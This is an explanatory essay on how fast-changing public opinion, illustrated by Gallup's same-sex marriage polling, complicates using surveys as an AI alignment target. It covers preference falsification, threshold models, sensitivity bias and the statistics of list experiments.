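# Measuring public values for AI alignment while opinion is changing fast

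## Why the date of a survey matters to an AI system

In March 1996 the American polling company Gallup asked a national sample whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid, with the same rights as traditional marriages, and 27% said it should. Gallup has repeated the question since, with small changes of wording. Support reached 71% in 2022, stayed there in 2023, and then fell to 69% in 2024 and 65% in May 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

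If a company had tried to build an AI system that reflected American values during those thirty years, the survey results available to it would have depended on the year. The newest poll showed a large majority against same-sex marriage in 1996 and support of more than two to one in 2023. Both polls were up to date, but neither was a good guide to what Americans would tell Gallup a few years later.

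| Gallup poll | Should be valid | Should not be valid | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | 27% | 68% | 5% |
| May 2004 | 42% | 55% | 3% |
| May 2009 | 40% | 57% | 3% |
| May 2011 | 53% | 45% | 3% |
| May 2015 | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| May 2019 | 63% | 36% | 1% |
| May 2022 | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| May 2023 | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| May 2024 | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| May 2025 | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| May 2026 | 65% | 32% | 3% |

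### Public opinion as an alignment target

An *alignment target* is the set of values, preferences or instructions that an AI system should follow. Much of any target is morally uncontroversial, such as doing what the user asks, not lying, and not helping anyone build a weapon. But a chatbot with millions of users can't avoid contested questions. Someone will ask it for a wedding speech for two men, or a school worksheet on what a family is, and it will have some default way of responding.

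The alignment target governs how the system behaves when nobody has asked about polls. Reporting poll results is a separate task. If a user asks how many Americans support same-sex marriage, the system should give the latest figure and its date.

The main reason to base an AI system's values on public opinion is that otherwise a few people at a company decide them. OpenAI gave roughly this reason when it surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared their views with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to act, and adopted some of the changes the comparison suggested. One limitation OpenAI listed is that its methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also argues for choosing values democratically, and concludes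 that developers may have to consult the affected populations again periodically, by voting or some other means.

Many people reject the premise that public opinion should decide which values AI systems follow. *Justice After Identity* (2026) lists average opinion as one possible target alongside expert judgment, democratic consensus, fundamental rights and the interests of the most vulnerable. It treats people's preferences as evidence about which target is right, but not as the deciding authority. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further, arguing that even coherent preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It concludes that AI should aim to be competent while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful, and should adapt to local values only within those limits.

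Requiring an AI system to act lawfully would make it less dependent on surveys, but the date would still matter. Until the Supreme Court's *Obergefell* decision in 2015, whether a same-sex couple could marry depended on which American state they lived in. A system required to follow the law would also have had to change its behaviour after the ruling.

### Rapid transitions and cascades

A *rapid opinion transition* is a large change in a population's answers to a moral or political question within years rather than generations. The rise from 1996 to 2022 took about a generation, so the term best fits the steep middle part, from May 2009 to May 2015, when support rose from 40% to 60%.

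The term describes only the answers and leaves open why they moved. One possible reason is an *opinion cascade*, a transition that feeds itself because each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next to do so. The idea draws on Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, a law review article mainly about public scares over pollution and other hazards. They distinguish two mechanisms:

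- In an *informational cascade*, people who know little about a matter take the apparent beliefs of others as evidence, and come to believe the same thing.
- In a *reputational cascade*, people want approval. They start talking as if they shared the view that seems to be winning, whatever they actually think.

Kuran and Sunstein write that in practice the two usually interact and can reinforce each other. Either can also spread through one region or social group without reaching the rest of the country.

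The difference matters when reading a poll because an informational cascade changes minds, while a purely reputational one changes only what people say, and both could produce the same rising trend. Publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure is called *preference falsification*. It can hide a change in opinion before the accepted answer flips and exaggerate the change afterwards. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) uses this idea to explain the East European revolutions of 1989. People had hidden their dislike of their governments, which made those governments look invincible, and open opposition was ready to grow explosively once enough people lost their fear.

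Gallup's series is not enough to determine whether the shift on same-sex marriage was a cascade. Support would also have risen steeply if millions of people had separately changed their minds after hearing the same arguments, or after a relative came out.

### What people say, what they think and what they will think

So the 65% figure from May 2026 could be read in three ways. It directly measures what Americans say now. People often take it as a measure of what Americans privately think now, and a developer whose system will be in use for years may be treating it as a guide to what Americans will think later.

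A little notation helps to keep these apart. Let $S_t$ be the share of people who state support at time $t$, $P_t$ the share who privately support it at that time, and $P_{t+h}$ the share who will privately support it $h$ years later. If a developer uses today's survey as a stand-in for later opinion, the error (leaving aside the luck of the sample) is

$$S_t - P_{t+h} = (S_t - P_t) + (P_t - P_{t+h}).$$

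The first bracket is the gap between stated and private opinion. Survey researchers call this gap *sensitivity bias* when it arises because the question is sensitive. The second bracket is the change in private opinion still to come.

Misreporting in a survey and later changes in opinion can cancel out. In a hypothetical case, 65% of people say they support a policy, 60% privately support it, and 66% will privately support it in four years. The survey is only one point below the later figure, because it overstated private support by five points and private support then rose by six. If private support had fallen to 54% instead, the survey would have been eleven points too high. A poll that matches a later result is therefore weak evidence that people answered honestly.

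**The gap between stated and private opinion is a measurement problem.** Each respondent had a private opinion on the day of the interview, and a better survey method could get closer to it. Gallup interviews people by telephone, so respondents tell their view to a stranger. List experiments try to keep that view private by asking people only how many items on a list they agree with.

Question order, as well as candour, may affect a poll's result. In May 2004, Gallup found 42% support for same-sex marriage when it asked about marriage after other questions on gay and lesbian rights. In four polls between February and July of that year without those earlier questions, it found between 32% and 36%. Opinion is unlikely to have jumped in May and fallen back by July, so the earlier questions probably raised the May figure. But question order can't explain all the variation between polls. In 2005,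 support was 28% and 39% in two polls about six weeks apart, both without the earlier questions.

People may also have no settled view to measure. Models are commonly trained on people's judgments of their responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that these judgments often express no genuine preference, so developers should check what a judgment means before working out how to combine thousands of them.

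A survey taken today can't show what people will think later, even if they answer honestly, so later opinion has to be forecast. In 2021, with support for same-sex marriage at 70%, Gallup wrote that its trend showed how quickly views can shift, "creating a new consensus". Support grew by an average of 1.7 points a year between 1996 and 2022, and at that pace it would have reached about 78% by 2026. Gallup instead found 65% that year, with most of the fall among Republicans.

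The turn in opinion was also hard to see as it happened. Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.* (2024) reasonably called that year's 69% statistically similar to the record of 71%. The 2026 poll of 1,001 adults has a margin of sampling error of ±4 points. If the earlier polls had the same margin, the margin for a difference between two polls is about 5.7 points, which the six-point fall since 2023 only just exceeds.

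A second series makes it more likely that the fall is real, but less clear when it happened. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) also tracks the share who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable. That share dropped from 71% to 64% between 2022 and 2023, while support for same-sex marriage did not change. The share is now 62%.

**Choosing among stated, private and later opinion is a question of ethics and politics.** Better statistics could measure how far apart the three are, but a developer that knew all of them exactly would still have to pick one. Stated opinion is at least what people will endorse in front of others. Private opinion is free of social pressure, which counts in its favour if the pressure is intimidation and against it if the pressure keeps people from voicing a prejudice they are ashamed of. Following later opinion might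 spare a system some mistakes that everyone will come to regret, but it would mean overruling people alive now on the basis of a forecast.

The same choice arises on a much smaller scale when one person's answers change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons over several sessions within about two weeks. Among the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, people changed their answer to the same comparison around 6 to 20% of the time on average. An AI system could follow the earlier answer, the later one, an average, or neither. Keswani and colleagues think the right choice depends on whether the person has adopted new values or was merely tired or distracted, and it's impossible to tell which from a record of choices alone.

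### The moving target in alignment research

The position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) separates three problems in specifying a target for alignment. The *normative* problem is deciding what the target should be. The *epistemic* problem is finding out what humans want and what consequences actions will have. The *dynamic* problem arises when the target changes over time, and Großmann's examples include views on gender and sexuality.

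The opinion survey fits this scheme fairly well. Whether people mean what they tell an interviewer is an epistemic question, how opinion changed between 1996 and 2026 is a dynamic one, and whether to use present or later opinion is a normative one. Forecasting is both epistemic and dynamic, since it means estimating how opinion will change.

Großmann also describes *performative target shift*, in which a widely used AI system may change the values people later judge it by. Pollsters have mostly been able to ignore this kind of complication.

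The paper's overall thesis is that alignment is ill-defined and cannot be solved in general. This is a much stronger claim than this section needs, and Großmann grants that developers can specify targets for narrow tasks. One reply, which the paper credits to Gabriel and Keeling, is to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process instead of with any fixed set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but thinks it moves the difficulty to defining the fair process. Someone must also decide how often to repeat the process, so the question of timing remains open.

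What happens if nobody does? Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, explore this in a mathematical model of people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps an estimate $M$ of its user's values $V$ and updates it at each step by

$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,M(t) + \lambda\,V(t),$$

where a small $\lambda$ means that the estimate changes slowly and goes stale. The user, meanwhile, drifts towards $M$, because a trusted assistant has influence. The assistant therefore pulls its user back towards an average of the user's own past. When conditions change and new values would serve people better, a strong and unvarying pull delays the adjustment, a result known as *value lock-in*. The model assumes this influence and does not measure it in real users, so it shows how lock-in could come about rather than how likely it is.

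Existing models already lag behind public opinion, even though no one chose a date for them to reflect. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models to estimate how the populations of 40 countries would answer questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. When the prompt named a country but no year, the models placed most countries close to their latest surveyed position. But for the 36 countries whose values had clearly changed, the survey round that best matched a model's answer was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, depending on the model. Naming the year of the latest survey in the prompt barely helped. The lag is a rough figure because the survey rounds are years apart. The test also measures only how models estimate other people's values, which may differ from the values the models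 act on.

A seven-year-old estimate of support for same-sex marriage would have been 60% in 2022, eleven points too low. In 2026 it would be 63%, two points too low but more accurate than the 2023 figure of 71%.

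## How a changing norm alters the answers people give

In Gallup's polls, most Americans opposed same-sex marriage in 1996, but only a minority did by 2022. Opponents whose views never changed probably found them more awkward to admit to a stranger on the telephone, while supporters probably found theirs easier to state. The gap between stated and private opinion may therefore change in size, or even direction, during such a shift.

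### Private and public preferences

The economist Timur Kuran built a formal model of preference falsification to study political revolutions. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) defines a person's *private preference* as the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their *public preference* as the position they convey to others.

People in the model choose what to say by weighing their reputation against their integrity:

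$$V(y \mid x) = R(y) + N(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the private preference and $y$ the public one. $R(y)$ is the benefit of being known to hold $y$, which grows with the number of people who publicly hold it. $N(y \mid x)$ is the satisfaction of speaking one's mind, which shrinks as $y$ moves away from $x$. The equation leaves out the effect of stating $y$ on the political outcome, because one person among millions has almost none.

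The integrity term explains why people don't all switch sides together. Many of the Shah of Iran's supporters went over to Khomeini as the Shah's defeat began to look likely, but some held out at great personal risk. In the model, these are the people who privately preferred the Shah most strongly, since pretending otherwise would hurt them most.

Private opinion can also change a lot in this model without anyone noticing. In one of Kuran's numerical cases, a fifth of the population wants a new order as strongly as the model allows, yet everyone publicly backs the government because nobody expects anyone else to oppose it. If people came to believe that the opposition had more than 15% support, the most discontented would openly join it. The slightly less discontented would follow, and so on until the whole population publicly supported the opposition, including any who still privately preferred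 the old government.

The theory is good at explaining why revolutions take people by surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy ended, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. But the theory is hard to test, because after any sudden change anyone can say that hidden preferences were there all along. The same mechanism may operate in survey interviews, but probably with much less force, because opposing the Shah could be dangerous, while disagreeing with a pollster about marriage usually causes a moment's embarrassment at most.

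### How one person can tip a group

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had earlier shown how much such chain reactions depend on who is in the group. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's *threshold* as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person does it too.

Suppose 100 people all privately support same-sex marriage, but each will say so only after a certain number of the others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to speak. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

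If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person speaks and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. Stated support is then 1% instead of 100%, although private support is still 100% and the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Granovetter's own version of the example is a riot. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, even though the two crowds are almost identical. The general rule is

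$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the share of people who have joined in by time $t$, and $F(r)$ is the share whose threshold is $r$ or lower. The process stops when $F(r) = r$.

Small changes in a real group probably matter less than they do in the example above. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to such changes, and so easier to predict. In the example, the chain would start again if either of the two people with a threshold of 2 happened to speak early. It is still risky, as Granovetter warned, to infer what individuals want from what the group ends up doing.

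### Four conditions for sensitivity bias

Kuran and Granovetter describe people who act in front of others. A survey interview is more private, and it isn't obvious that the same pressures reach it. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that the sensitivity of a question distorts a respondent's answer only if four things are all true:

1. The respondent has some person or organisation in mind when deciding how to answer. It might be the interviewer, a spouse in the next room, an employer or the government. It can also be the respondent's own self.
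2. The respondent thinks that this person or organisation could learn the answer, or make a good guess at it.
3. The respondent thinks it would prefer a particular answer.
4. The respondent thinks that failing to give that answer would have a cost, such as embarrassment, a fine or violence.

These effects all depend on what the respondent believes. An interviewer with no view on marriage can still bias answers if respondents assume the interviewer has one, and a promise of confidentiality helps only if respondents trust it.

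In a telephone poll, an interviewer hears every answer, so respondents who care what the interviewer thinks may misreport a view they expect the interviewer to disapprove of. A changing norm can change which view that is. Someone who assumed in 1996 that the interviewer disapproved of same-sex marriage might assume in 2022 that the interviewer approved, and asking the same question in the same way in both years would not remove that difference. Partway through the transition, some respondents may be unable to tell which answer the interviewer prefers, so they have no reason to misreport. Others may guess, and their guesses may differ.

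This account doesn't explain all misreporting. People who wrongly say they voted may have forgotten that they didn't, which Blair and colleagues class as a memory error rather than sensitivity bias. If people are hiding a prejudice from themselves, a more private way of asking won't reveal it.

### A transition worked through

Let $p$ be the share of people who truly support a policy, $u$ the share of supporters who hide it, and $o$ the share of opponents who claim to support it. If everyone answers, then

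$$\text{reported support} = p(1-u) + (1-p)\,o.$$

The first term is the share of people who support the policy and say so, and the second is the share who oppose it but claim to support it. Subtracting $p$ gives the sensitivity bias, $(1-p)\,o - pu$. The formula combines Blair and colleagues' separate expressions for overreporting and underreporting.

The figures below are invented for illustration. They describe a country where people at first find it awkward to express support and are later expected to express it.

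| Stage | True support ($p$) | Supporters who hide it ($u$) | Opponents who claim support ($o$) | Reported support | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 20% | 2% | 33.2% | −6.8 |
| Middle | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Late | 55% | 2% | 20% | 62.9% | +7.9 |

True support rises by 15 points and reported support by nearly 30, so the polls make the change look about twice as fast as it is. No poll is off by more than 7.9 points, but the measured change is off by 14.7 because the early poll is too low and the late one too high.

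A constant bias would not distort the trend, because subtracting one poll from another would remove it. We can reasonably hope for a constant bias when the norm is stable, but not when the norm is changing.

Reported support can rise or fall even when nobody changes their mind. If true support stayed at 50% throughout, the early rates of misreporting would give reported support of 41% and the late rates 59%. If true support stayed at 55% after the late stage, but opponents felt freer to speak and the share of them who pretend to be supporters dropped from 20% to 5%, reported support would fall from 62.9% to about 56%. The fall in Gallup's figure since 2023 could in principle be partly due to opponents answering more truthfully, as well as to real changes of mind.

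Researchers also cannot work out true support from a single poll. A result of 62.9% fits the late stage in the table, where true support is 55%, but it fits equally well if true support is 70%, about one supporter in ten hides it, and no opponents pretend to be supporters. Distinguishing between these cases requires outside evidence about $u$ and $o$, such as a list experiment or a secret ballot.

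The invented biases are plausible in size. Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments on many subjects and found that sensitivity bias was typically below 10 points, and about zero in some domains. Those are averages with wide variation around them, so they don't show that bias on any one issue reverses as the norm changes. Only evidence specific to same-sex marriage can show whether that happened there.

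### A correct total with the wrong groups

In the middle stage, a tenth of each side misreports, but the errors cancel and the poll's total is exactly right. A researcher who knew the true total would see no bias and might conclude that everyone had answered honestly.

The subgroup figures could still be badly wrong. Suppose the country consists of equal numbers of city and country people:

| Group | True support | Who misreports | Reported support |
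|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60% | A quarter of opponents claim support | 70% |
| Country | 40% | A quarter of supporters hide it | 30% |
| Everyone | 50% | A tenth of each side | 50% |

City and country residents are 20 points apart in their private views but 40 points apart in the poll. An AI developer who used the poll results to set different defaults for the two groups would build in a disagreement twice as large as the real one.

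Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, studied this kind of cancellation with simulated surveys of 2,000 people. One group felt pressure to hide a trait and the other felt pressure to claim it. As the second group grew, the estimated bias for the whole sample shrank quickly towards zero, even though people in both groups still misreported.

They think different social groups probably disagree about which views are acceptable, and give same-sex marriage as one example. Their evidence from real surveys is weaker. Several list experiments have found apparent differences in bias between groups, but the differences were too small to establish, with conventional statistical confidence, that the biases ran in opposite directions. Measuring bias within a subgroup takes very large samples, so the lack of clear cases isn't strong evidence that such cases are rare.

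### People who decline to answer

Respondents who don't want to lie or to give an unpopular opinion can say they don't know. *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (Berinsky, 1999) examined a 1992 American survey that asked whether the federal government should see to it that black and white children went to the same schools. 35.3% of respondents took no side. The question made this easy by first asking whether they had been concerned enough about the matter to favour one.

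Berinsky modelled whether people gave an opinion together with which opinion they gave. After allowing for age, education, political knowledge and other measured traits, people who were more likely to answer were also more likely to favour integration. Berinsky concluded that some opponents had said "don't know" to avoid stating their view, so the published figures overstated support for integration. This is an inference from a statistical pattern and depends on the model being right. In its favour, the same method came closer to the result of New York's 1989 mayoral election, a racially charged contest, than the raw pre-election polls did.

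As Berinsky points out, some of the people who kept quiet may have had objections to the policy that they feared would sound racist, so their silence does not show that they were racists.

Refusals can bias a poll even if nobody lies. Suppose that 55% of people support a policy and all of them say so, while a fifth of opponents decline to answer. Supporters then make up 60.4% of the people who give an opinion (55 of every 91). The reporting formula does not account for this error because it applies only when everyone answers.

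In Gallup's marriage polls, few opponents could be concealing their view by answering "no opinion". Only 3% of the sample gave that answer in May 2026, so even if all of them were opponents, opposition would rise only from 32% to 35%. But that 3% doesn't include people who never agreed to be interviewed, and their views could differ from those of the people who did.

### Whether there is a private opinion to hide

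Everything so far assumes that each person really is a supporter or an opponent, whatever they tell the interviewer. Blair and colleagues' definition of sensitivity bias explicitly requires one true value per person, and it fails if people have no specific attitude.

The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman think that most people have no fixed attitude on most issues. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) starts with evidence that people's survey answers change. When interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions about relations with Russia and about government services in January and June 1980, only 45 to 55% gave the same answer both times, and around 30% would have done so by chance.

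Philip Converse suggested that many people have no real opinion and pick an answer almost at random, out of politeness. Christopher Achen argued that people do have stable attitudes, but that vague questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman later proposed that people hold conflicting considerations and answer a question by averaging over whichever ones come to mind. Recent events and earlier questions affect which ones do.

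One teacher, interviewed twice, strongly favoured more government spending in May, citing a crisis in education. A month later the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. When interviewers had people talk through an issue before answering, roughly three quarters showed some sign of being torn. In an older experiment, 37% of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the country, but the figure was 73% among those first asked about letting American reporters into Russia.

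The theory also predicts that people who think harder before answering should give steadier answers. Zaller and Feldman's data did not show this, though the two versions of their survey handled "no opinion" differently, which may have obscured the effect.

It is unclear how far the theory applies to same-sex marriage. Zaller and Feldman expect steadier answers on issues close to everyday life, and they accept that some people hold thoroughly consistent views. A woman who wants to marry her girlfriend, or a priest who has preached against same-sex marriage for years, presumably doesn't make up an answer on the spot. But Gallup's 2004 results seem to have depended on the questions asked beforehand, which suggests that some respondents had less settled views.

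For those people, it's hard to say what a false answer would be. If everyone in a country would say yes on six days out of ten, a poll would find 60% support without anyone lying, but no particular 60% of the population would be the supporters. A changing norm could also raise that figure without persuading or intimidating anyone, because after a month of wedding pictures in the news, for example, reasons in favour would come to mind more often.

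Berinsky's account allows for both ideas. People may well put an opinion together when asked, but they then have to decide whether to say it aloud, a social step that Zaller and Feldman's model leaves out. On this view, $p$ is the share of people who would form a favourable judgment at the time of the interview, while $u$ and $o$ describe what happens between the judgment and the answer. The formula still works, but $p$ now depends partly on the week's news and the order of the questions. More privacy could bring reported support closer to $p$ without making $p$ steadier.

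A more radical objection is that an answer may not be meant to report a belief. In *How We Do Things with Surveys*, Neblo, Minozzi and Green (2025) argue that respondents also use their answers to show loyalty to a group, uphold a norm or annoy a pollster they think is biased. For example, a person who falsely claims to have voted may be saying that voting matters. They conclude that it is a mistake to treat social desirability as only measurement error, though they grant that reporting beliefs is almost certainly the most important thing respondents do.

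If an opponent of same-sex marriage tells Gallup that they support it, their answer is a poor guide to how they would vote in secret. It may still be good evidence of what they think a decent person is now supposed to say, which a developer also needs to know when building an AI system that has to talk to strangers about marriage.

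## List experiments: design, assumptions and precision

In a list experiment, people report only how many statements on a list apply to them, so a researcher can estimate how common a sensitive view is without finding out who holds it. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the method in a 1984 dissertation and used it to study drug use. It appeals to researchers studying changing opinions because they can use it to estimate $p$, the share of true supporters, without knowing how many supporters hide their view or how many opponents pretend to share it.

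### From counts to a percentage

The standard design has four steps:

1. The researcher chooses $J$ ordinary statements, usually three to five, known as control items.
2. A random half of the sample gets only these. The other half gets the same $J$ statements plus the sensitive one, so its list has $J+1$.
3. Each person gives a single number, the count of statements that apply.
4. The researcher subtracts the average count in the first group (the control group) from the average in the second (the treatment group):

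$$\hat p = \bar Y_{\text{treatment}} - \bar Y_{\text{control}}$$

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the control items should add the same amount to both averages. The sensitive statement adds one to the count only for people who agree with it, so the difference between the averages estimates the share who agree. For example, the control items might be owning a dog, having flown in the past year and speaking a second language, and the sensitive statement might be that same-sex couples should be allowed to marry. If the control group averages 1.2 and the treatment group 1.8, estimated support is 60%.

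Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey taken after Kenya's 2007 election and analysed by the political scientist Eric Kramon. The control list had four items about the campaign, such as seeing posters or meeting a politician. The list for one treatment group had a fifth item, receiving money from a party or politician.

| Items reported | Control list | List with "received money" |
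|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 people | 235 people |
| 2 | 235 | 280 |
| 3 | 72 | 96 |
| 4 | 25 | 30 |
| 5 | – | 12 |
| Average count | 1.73 | 1.93 |

The difference is 0.20, so about 20% of Kenyans had received money. For another group, the fifth item was having voted for someone *because* of such a payment, and the same subtraction gives about 23%. The true share for the second item can't be higher than for the first, since people can't vote because of money they didn't receive. But each estimate has a standard error of about five points, so chance easily explains the discrepancy.

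### Two assumptions about respondents

The subtraction gives the right answer on average only if two assumptions hold, which Blair, Coppock and Moor call "no design effects" and "no liars" (*Supplementary Materials for When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias*).

**No design effects** means that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the others. The assumption fails if people judge the statements against one another, or if a longer list makes them count differently. It also fails if people lower their count to make clear that the sensitive statement is not true of them. If 5% of the treatment group report two items fewer than they should, the estimate drops by ten percentage points.

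**No liars** means that people include the sensitive statement in their count exactly when it applies to them. The list encourages honesty by hiding people's answers, but it can't hide everyone's. In the Kenyan survey, the 12 people who reported all five items had admitted to taking money. Someone who reports zero has denied every statement, including the sensitive one.

Hatz and Randahl point out that whether the highest or lowest count causes problems depends on which answer is embarrassing. That answer may change during an opinion transition. With the marriage list above, a count of four reveals a supporter and a count of zero reveals an opponent. Supporters probably had more reason to worry in 1996, and opponents in 2022. Researchers reduce the problem by including one item that nearly everyone would count and one that almost nobody would, and a list used for decades needs both.

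People can also get the count wrong without meaning to deceive anyone. A list question takes more effort than a yes-or-no question, and some respondents just give a plausible number. Kuhn and Vivyan (2021), in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, show what this does to the estimate. If a share $\lambda$ of people answer carelessly, and their views are otherwise typical, the expected result is

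$$(1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,d,$$

where $d$ is the difference between the careless people's average answers to the two lists. Suppose they choose at random among the available numbers. They will average $J/2$ on the short list and $(J+1)/2$ on the long one, so $d$ is one half whatever they believe.

Random answers pull every estimate towards 50%. If a fifth of respondents answer this way, true support of 20% appears as 26% and true support of 80% appears as 74%, so a 60-point rise would look like 48 points. When true support is near 50%, the estimated level would be nearly right, but the estimated change would still be a fifth too small.

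### The cost in precision

Even if both assumptions hold, list experiments are very noisy. Blair and colleagues give formulas for the variance of each method, which is the square of its standard error. For a direct question put to $N$ people,

$$\text{Var}_{\text{direct}} = \frac{p(1-p)+\delta(1-\delta)-2\delta(1-p)}{N-1},$$

where $\delta$ is the share of the sample who hold the view but deny it. This looks complicated, but it is the ordinary variance of a yes-or-no question to which a share $p-\delta$ say yes. For a list experiment with two equal groups,

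$$\text{Var}_{\text{list}} = \frac{p(1-p)+4V+4C}{N-1}.$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the control-item count across respondents, and $C$ is the covariance between that count and the sensitive view. $V$ is multiplied by four because each average comes from half the sample, which doubles its variance, and the variances of the two averages add when one is subtracted from the other.

Their example has 2,000 people, of whom half hold the view and a tenth of the whole sample hide it. It uses the averages from past studies, $V = 0.75$ and $C = 0.025$. The numerator is then 0.24 for the direct question and 3.35 for the list experiment, which gives standard errors of 1.10 and 4.09 percentage points. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the precision of 2,000 direct answers.

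About nine tenths of the list experiment's variance comes from the $4V$ term, which is unrelated to the sensitive view. This term reflects differences in how many of the non-sensitive items, such as those about dogs or languages, apply to each person.

A biased but precise method can be further from the truth than an unbiased but noisy one. Researchers usually compare the two by root mean square error, which combines bias and chance error into one typical distance from the truth. By this measure, the list experiment is better if the direct question's bias is larger than about 5.6 points with 1,000 people, or 3.9 points with 2,000. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* gives these figures, correcting the 5.5 and 4 in the article's results text. They are among eleven corrections to that text, none of which changes a conclusion.

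Showing that a bias exists is much harder. With 1,000 people, a study that compares a list experiment with a direct question has an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if the bias is more than about 16 points. With 2,000 people, the formulas give a threshold of about 12 points. If the true bias were five points, a study of that size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. So even when the two methods roughly agree, the direct question may still have a bias large enough to matter to anyone using the poll.

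### Measuring change with two surveys

Change is harder to measure than a level because both surveys contribute noise. Two list experiments with 2,000 people each, several years apart, give a standard error on the change of

$$\sqrt{4.09^2 + 4.09^2} \approx 5.8 \text{ points}.$$

For an 80% chance of detection, the true change has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 16 points.

Gallup's measure of support for same-sex marriage rose 20 points between May 2009 and May 2015. Two such surveys would very probably have detected a rise that large in private support. Gallup's measure has fallen six points since 2023, and two surveys would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a fall of that size in private support. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 14,600 people in each survey.

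With 2,000 people in each list experiment, adding five yearly surveys between the first and last would reduce the standard error on a six-year change only from 5.8 to about 4.6 percentage points. Even that reduction requires opinion to change at a constant rate.

Detecting a change in the *bias* requires both a list experiment and a direct question at each date. With 2,000 respondents per method at each date, the bias must shift by about 17 points to give an 80% chance of detecting the change. In the hypothetical transition described earlier, the bias shifted by 14.7 points, a change these surveys would miss about 30% of the time.

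### Getting more from the same sample

Several design changes reduce the noise. The table shows the variance reductions that Blair and colleagues collected from earlier work, and how each would change the 4.09-point standard error in their example.

| Design | Cut in variance | Standard error with 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard list experiment | – | 4.1 points |
| Double list | 50% | 2.9 |
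| Better-chosen control items | 40–55% | 2.7–3.2 |
| List and direct answers combined | 12–50% | 2.9–3.8 |
| Known vote totals added | 88% | 1.4 |

The gains can't simply be added together. The row for control items probably overstates the gain, because the 4.09 points already reflect the lists researchers have used, and some of those were presumably well designed.

In a **double list**, everyone answers two lists with different control items. Half the sample sees the sensitive statement on the first list and the other half sees it on the second, so everyone is asked about it once. Even with this improvement, two surveys of 2,000 people each could reliably detect only changes of about 11 or 12 points.

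**Negatively correlated control items** are statements that tend not to apply to the same person, such as preferring to holiday in a city and preferring to holiday in the countryside. Most people will then count about the same number of control items, which makes $V$ small and the estimate more precise. But some variation in the control count is needed to protect respondents. If everybody's control count were exactly two, anyone who answered three on the longer list would have revealed their view.

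**Combining list and direct answers** means accepting a direct "yes" as true and using the list only for people who say no. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2015), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, give the estimator

$$\hat p = \bar D + (1-\bar D)\,\hat p_{\text{no}},$$

where $\bar D$ is the share who say yes to the direct question and $\hat p_{\text{no}}$ is the list estimate among the rest. If 50% say yes, and the list suggests that a tenth of the others secretly agree, the estimate is 55%. They prove that in large samples this is more precise than the list alone. The proof requires that nobody falsely says yes to the direct question.

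**Known vote totals** improve precision the most. Chou, Imai and Rosenfeld used the official result of a vote on an anti-abortion measure to make list estimates of support for it more precise. But researchers can do this only where a suitable vote has taken place, and an old result can't correct a new survey once opinion has changed.

### When groups misreport in opposite directions

The assumption that nobody falsely says yes is reasonable for shoplifting, but much less safe for a view that some people feel pressure to hide and others to claim.

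In the earlier example, false supporters in the city and hidden supporters in the country cancelled out, so true and reported support were both 50%. A very large list experiment would also give 50%, because the plain difference in averages is still correct for the whole population. Comparing it with the direct question would therefore reveal no bias.

The combined estimator would do worse. Half the sample say yes, and the list shows that a tenth of those who say no are really supporters, so the estimate is 55%. This is five points too high because it counts the city's false supporters as genuine. Hatz and Randahl found the same kind of overestimate in their simulations, while the plain difference in averages remained unbiased.

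Aronow and colleagues offer a check on their method. Among people who say yes to the direct question, the sensitive statement should raise the average count by exactly one. In the city and country example, the increase would be only 0.9, because a tenth of those people don't really agree. The check often misses such problems in small samples. When a fifth of the yes answers were false, it detected the problem about 30% of the time with 200 yes answers and about 80% of the time with 800.

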